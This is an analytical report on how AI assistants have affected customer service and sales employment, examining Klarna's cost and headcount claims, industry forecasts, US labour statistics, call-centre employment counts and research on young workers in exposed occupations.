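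For the third quarter of 2025, Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) give $53 million, up from $44 million, while CX Dive gives $50 million, up from $42 million. The lower pair probably excludes share-based pay. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US stock market regulator, gives an "adjusted" fourth-quarter figure that excludes it. Both pairs show a rise of about a fifth.

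Part of the increase comes from exchange rates. Klarna reports in dollars, so its costs in euros or kronor look larger when the dollar weakens. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the adjusted cost grew by 10 percent as reported but by 2 percent after Klarna removed this effect. The same correction lowers growth in purchase volume from 32 to 23 percent, so the fall in unit cost is about the same either way.

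The timing gives limited support to Leggett's suspicion about the share listing. If Klarna had held back spending before its shares began trading in September 2025, it would probably have spent more afterwards. Costs did rise most sharply in the quarter of the listing. But they were already higher than a year earlier in the second quarter, before the listing, and unit cost kept falling after it. The new human agents may explain some of the increase, though a two-person pilot costs almost nothing, and the accounts do not list the scheme separately.

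Unit cost may not fall for much longer. Klarna (2026) reported 3.8 million transactions a day in August 2026. If the second-quarter rate was the same, that quarter's $58 million cost comes to about 17 cents per transaction, only two cents less than at the start of 2025. Purchase volume grew by just 10 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $36.1 billion (Klarna, 2026). With growth that slow, the cost per dollar of purchases falls from a year earlier only if the third-quarter cost is below about $58 million, the second-quarter level.

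### What else changed in the cost line

Other factors make it hard to isolate the AI assistant's contribution. The customer service line also covers operations, and the published accounts do not split the two. In 2024 Klarna also sold Klarna Checkout, which ran payment pages for online shops, at a gain of 1.8 billion Swedish kronor (*Annual Report 2025*). Some support work may have left with that business, but probably little, because removing the business from the earlier year's figures leaves the customer service line unchanged in the comparison Klarna (2025) published with its third-quarter results.

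The changing mix of purchases is a more serious complication. Use of Klarna's payment card has grown quickly, and by the end of 2025 the card accounted for 15 percent of all transactions. A person who pays for groceries in a shop has no parcel to trace and rarely anything to return. Such purchases probably generate few questions, so as their share grows, cost per transaction would fall even if nobody improved customer service.

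Klarna also has to pay for the software's engineers and language model. If it books those costs under technology, the customer service line shows the saving without the expense. Spending on technology and product development rose from $309 million to $358 million in the first nine months of 2025. Most of that increase may be unrelated to the AI assistant, but Klarna's $60 million saving is hard to evaluate without knowing whether the company deducted such costs.

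### Why total headcount is a poor guide

Siemiatkowski often cites a different number, the fall in Klarna's own workforce, which shrank from 5,527 in December 2022 to 3,422 in December 2024 and 2,907 by late 2025. Morningstar's *Klarna Group PLC*, a company profile from spring 2026, gives the most recent count, 2,831. That matches the 49 percent reduction since 2022 that Klarna (2026) announced in February.

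Natural attrition explains most of the decline in Klarna's workforce. Siemiatkowski had put attrition at 20 percent a year, which with no hiring would have left about 3,540 people after two years, close to the actual number. In May 2025 he expected a workforce of about 2,500 within a year and thought the decline would very likely speed up over that period. From the end of 2024 to the latest count, the workforce shrank by about 17 percent, more slowly than it would have through attrition alone.

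Klarna's headcount is even less useful for measuring customer service jobs, because the agents worked for suppliers and were never counted. Klarna could have stopped using 700 agents, or hired 700 more through the same suppliers, without changing its headcount. If the agents in the new pilot are freelancers, they are excluded too. The omission also inflates Klarna's revenue per employee, which had reached $1.24 million by the end of 2025, because the company divides its revenue only by its own employees, although a few thousand people employed elsewhere were answering its customers.

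Klarna's November 2026 shopping assistant is separate from the AI assistant that answers customer service questions. The figures of 853 full-time equivalents and $60 million, which Klarna had announced a year earlier, do not include use of the shopping assistant.

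## Forecasts and job counts for call centres and sales

In April 2024, two months after Klarna's announcement, K Krithivasan, the head of the large Indian IT and outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services, told the Financial Times that AI would leave a "minimal" need for call centres in as soon as a year. He added that there had been no job reduction so far, according to Australian Financial Review's *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024). A year later call centres still employed millions of people, so the forecast in that form was wrong. His full wording was softer, as CX Today quotes him describing "an ideal phase" in which software could predict a call before the customer made it. Krithivasan has since told the Financial Times that AI will not disrupt the $300 billion outsourcing industry, Storyboard18 reports.

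At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the main example (Thubron, *Sam Altman warns AI could wipe out entire job categories*). By September he was "confident" only that "a lot of" the people who do this work by phone or computer would lose their jobs (Roche, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*). Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts the July forecast with continued growth in the Philippines. That growth counts against any expectation that the jobs would vanish within a year, but Altman never gave a date.

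### Gartner's forecasts and surveys

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicts in *50% of Organizations Will Abandon Plans to Reduce Customer Service Workforce* (2025) that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to cut their service staff significantly will have dropped the plan. Three months earlier, it had predicted that software would resolve 80 percent of common customer service problems without human help by 2029. Both predictions can come true, because common problems may make up most of the contacts but a much smaller share of the work. At Klarna, the AI assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the agents' workload.

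Gartner's forecast that companies would abandon their plans by 2027 soon circulated as news that they were already doing so. ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’* reported in its headline that half of enterprises "are now backtracking", although Gartner had not counted any companies that had already backtracked.

Gartner's *None of the Fortune 500 Companies Will Have Fully Eliminated* (2025) predicts that all of America's 500 largest companies will still have human customer service in 2028, though with fewer agents. This forecast is hard to get wrong, because a company that kept ten agents out of 10,000 would satisfy it. Gartner's *Half of Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI* (2026) predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for cuts will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. This forecast is hard to check, because outsiders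 will struggle to tell a renamed agent from a new kind of employee.

The firm's surveys are more useful. Gartner's *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) found that 20 percent of service leaders reported cutting staff because of AI by late 2025, and that 42 percent of organisations were hiring specialists to run the software. In a survey published in April, Gartner (2026) found that 31 percent had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned them by early 2027. The second figure includes planned layoffs, so the two can't be compared directly. The same survey found that 63 percent were letting frontline headcount shrink through attrition, which is how Klarna reduced its own workforce. Companies don't announce these cuts as layoffs, and there are no dismissed workers to interview, so press reports of layoffs will miss most of them.

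### The official American projection

The most cautious forecast is in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 occupational profile, *Customer Service Representatives*. The Bureau expects the number of these jobs to fall from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, a loss of 5.3 percent. It attributes the fall to self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, especially in retail. It also expects some companies to keep their own service centres for complicated matters such as refunds. The category includes people at service desks in shops as well as contact-centre agents.

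A decline of that size requires few dismissals. The Bureau expects 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation. The loss of 141,800 jobs over ten years is about 14,000 a year, so employers would reach it by not filling about one vacated job in 20.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where the evidence of a lasting change is convincing, according to the technical note to *Employment Projections* (2026). The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that. The projection therefore estimates what would happen if AI changed jobs at about the pace of earlier technologies, and it is poor evidence that AI will do so.

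The Bureau's projection may already be too mild. According to the Daily Herald, the Bureau's own survey of employers shows that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. That is nearly as many jobs as the Bureau projected the occupation would lose in ten years. At that pace, the occupation would lose almost two-fifths of its jobs in a decade. The comparison is rough, because each annual estimate pools about three years of employers' answers and the Bureau advises against reading much into one year's change. But pooling usually smooths out changes, so it probably does not explain the whole drop.

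### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American customer-management software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had allowed it to cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. That is a 44 percent cut, about twice the share that Klarna claimed among its outsourced agents.

Salesforce also sells AI assistants to other companies, so its own support department serves as an advertisement. Even so, it would find it hard to misstate for long whether the department employs 9,000 people or 5,000. The 4,000 are roles removed, not people dismissed, since Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees to other work. Outsiders can't check how much of the department's work went to software and how much stopped or moved elsewhere. In September 2026 Salesforce gave a milder forecast for the Philippines, where it expects AI to take over repetitive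 tasks while employees handle harder ones (Calimag, 2026, *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*).

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025 it announced plans to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI assistant for phone calls. The bank said the assistant had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and let the agents stay.

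The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have prompted doubts. Divided among 45 agents, that is about 44 calls each. If an agent works 30 productive hours a week, each call would have to take about 40 minutes to fill them. Unless the calls were that long, the AI assistant had saved fewer than 45 jobs' worth of work, even if the bank counted the calls correctly.

Disappointments like this are common across business AI. The 2,000 chief executives IBM surveyed in 2025 reported that only about one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return, and that 16 percent had spread across the whole company. The survey covers every kind of AI project, so it doesn't show how often customer service projects fail, and some projects that hadn't delivered the expected return may have been too new to deliver it.

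### Counting call-centre workers

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, has the widest coverage. Revelio is a workforce data company that builds its counts from career profiles people post online and adjusts for groups who post fewer of them. It estimates that global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since 2009, and the latest drop was the steepest.

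The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other white-collar employment, but after the launch of ChatGPT it stalled or fell while other white-collar jobs kept growing. This comparison makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but it can't distinguish the effect of AI from that of other changes that affect only call centres, such as a better app or a clearer website.

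Revelio also followed people who left call-centre jobs in these middle-income countries. Of those who moved to another job, half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software and data work, or "customer success", which means helping business clients get value from a product. Median pay in those moves rose by 7 to 13 percent. Many of these people presumably resigned, given the industry's high turnover, so the figures cover more than workers displaced by software.

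In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre and business process companies added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. The count comes from the industry's own association. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the association presents the increase as a rebuttal of fears about AI, but expects growth to slow from about 4 percent to 2.8 percent in 2026.

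The association's total includes employees who do accounting, personnel administration and content moderation for foreign clients, so the 60,000 may not all be agents. Revenue grew 6.9 percent to $33.9 billion, faster than employment, so revenue per worker rose about 3 percent to $20,200. The increase may reflect AI, higher prices or a shift to better-paid services. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) also describes rising revenue and slowing job growth in the industry.

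The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has also lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan calculates that the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while the new one requires about 4 percent, close to the industry's 3.7 percent growth in 2025. The old target was unrealistic with or without AI, so the downgrade is weak evidence of automation.

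South Africa's industry is growing too. *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the country's industry association counted 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, the best result since 2018.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Total job counts can hide a change in who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow the same firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

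Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10 percent. The authors combine these into one number:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be had it kept pace with their peers'. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

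The 19 percent figure covers all exposed occupations, including software development, so it is not an estimate for customer service. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, has published a chart for customer service representatives alone, based on an earlier round of the same data. In that chart too, employment fell among the youngest workers and held steady or grew among older ones.

This result seems at odds with the experiments with agent-assist tools, in which beginners gained the most. Tools that make newcomers productive sooner should make them more attractive to hire, but a contact centre may also need fewer of them if each gets up to speed in two months instead of eight. And if a separate AI assistant takes the simple questions, there is less work that a newcomer can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the declines in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks,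 and flat or rising employment where they use it to complement their own work; customer service includes both kinds of use.

Critics have blamed the gap on high interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). The researchers answer that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

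### How the counts fit together

| Count | Who is in it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide, estimated from online profiles | 5.3% below December 2023 |
| Philippine industry association | All employees of contact-centre and business process companies | About +4% in 2025 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US customer service representatives, from a survey of employers | −4.8% in the year to May 2025 |
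| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, from payrolls | 19% behind less-exposed peers in June 2026 |

Offshoring explains much of the apparent conflict. If a company closes 1,000 jobs in Ohio and opens 600 in Manila, the American and global counts fall and the Philippine count rises. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The cross-border retailer's live translation for its agents in the Philippines is an example. Some American jobs may therefore have disappeared because software made it easier to use agents abroad, rather than because it did the agents' work.

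Politics could reverse that flow. Punongbayan notes that a bill in the US Congress and proposals from the communications regulator would discourage companies from sending calls abroad, and that clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect. A slowdown in Philippine hiring in 2027 would therefore not necessarily be due to AI alone.

Part of the fall since 2023 may be a return to normal, because call centres took on many people during the pandemic, when customers could not visit shops and bank branches. Self-service has also been removing simple calls since long before ChatGPT. Cheaper service could add jobs, because companies may offer help where they offered none before. When agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, as at the American software company, the number of agents stays the same only if the number of problems they handle also rises by 15 percent.

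Revelio finds call-centre work stalled or shrinking across middle-income countries, but the Philippines, one of the biggest employers among them, reports steady growth. The two sources may define the work differently, or the Philippines may be winning work from its rivals. Neither source is a full count of workers. Revelio's estimate is less reliable if agents post or update profiles less often than other workers, and the Philippine association has an interest in reporting growth.

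### Shop staff, telephone sellers and business representatives

Sales jobs vary too much to follow a single trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects overall sales employment to shrink by 1.4 percent by 2035, partly because of AI in the sales process and partly because of online shopping. The figures for individual occupations come from two of its tables, *Occupations with the largest job declines* and *Fastest declining occupations*.

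| Occupation | US jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 3,998,100 | −0.3% |
| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | −6.5% |
| Telemarketers | 60,900 | −21.4% |

Retail salespersons advise customers in shops, fetch goods and close the sale. The software in the online retailer's experiments answered product questions, wrote descriptions and improved searches. This is similar to the advice shop staff give, but the software can't do physical tasks such as helping a customer try on shoes. The larger threat to shop staff is that customers buy online instead. AI could speed up that shift if it makes online shops better at selling, but an experiment on one website can't show whether its extra sales would otherwise have gone to physical shops. The Bureau's 2025 figure covers a single year, and the projection of almost no change is a forecast, so neither is evidence of how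 AI has affected shop jobs so far.

Telemarketers do the sales work most like a call-centre agent's, often from a script. Software can now hold such a conversation, but in February 2024 the US communications regulator ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial one, so a company generally needs a person's consent before calling with it. Telemarketers are projected to lose a large percentage of their jobs, but this amounts to only 13,000 jobs, a small fraction of the loss among customer service representatives. The telemarketer category also leaves out many people who sell by phone under another job title.

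Business sales representatives find potential clients, work out what they need, negotiate and keep the account. Software now drafts their messages, summarises their calls and follows up on enquiries. Benioff has said that Salesforce never called back more than 100 million people who had made enquiries, because it had too few staff, and that its software now responds to everyone who gets in touch. Much of this is work that nobody was doing before, as with the retailer's unanswered questions.

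Employment in some sales jobs has already fallen. The Daily Herald reports that the number of wholesale and manufacturing representatives, excluding those who sell technical and scientific products, fell by 28,670, or 2.3 percent, in the year to May 2025. That is more than the Bureau expects them to lose in ten years, since they are not on its list of the 30 largest projected losses, which ends at about 13,000 jobs. Employment of sales engineers, who sell complex technical products, fell by 13.2 percent between May 2022 and May 2025. Many of them sell to or for technology companies, which cut staff heavily in that period after overhiring, so AI is at most one possible cause.

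The Bureau has not yet published 2026 counts for any of these sales occupations. Its newest figures are for May 2025, before much of the software now offered to sales departments existed.
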